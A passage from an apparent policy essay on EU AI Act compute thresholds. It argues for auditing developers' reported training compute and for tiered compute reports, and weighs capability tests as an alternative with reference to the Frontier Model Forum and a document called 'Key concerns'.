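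A developer whose understated compute total falls below a threshold also avoids any audit that applies only above it. An audit of the total would therefore have to start lower. For the EU threshold, 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP would be a sensible starting point, because adding the Commission's 30% margin brings it to about 10^25.

### Should the effort go into capability tests instead?

Many developers would prefer to measure what a model can do. In its brief on safety frameworks, the Frontier Model Forum says that compute thresholds are at best an initial filter, because better algorithms may produce high-risk systems with less compute than expected. Capability thresholds have become the most common kind in developers' own frameworks. *Key concerns* also calls capability tests the best metric. On this view, even a precise compute figure measures the wrong thing, and the engineers who produce it would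 be more useful testing models.

That is a good argument against relying on compute alone. But *Key concerns* acknowledges that benchmarks don't yet provide enough legal certainty, because models quickly reach the top scores, new tests keep replacing old ones and there is no standard approach. It therefore asks for capability tests only as an optional alternative to compute thresholds. These tests also come too late for the first notification, which a developer may have to send before training begins.

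A compute report takes little work by comparison. Developers already have most of the inputs, and *Key concerns* acknowledges that they will have to track compute anyway to calculate their energy use. Most of them wouldn't need the full report either, because only developers close to a threshold would have to account for every stage. The Frontier Model Forum suggests starting with a rough calculation and using the result to decide whether more precision is worthwhile. A developer whose chips could have performed at most 3 × 10^24 FLOP could submit that upper bound, and one at 5 × 10^25 could accept the EU duties and submit an ordinary estimate.
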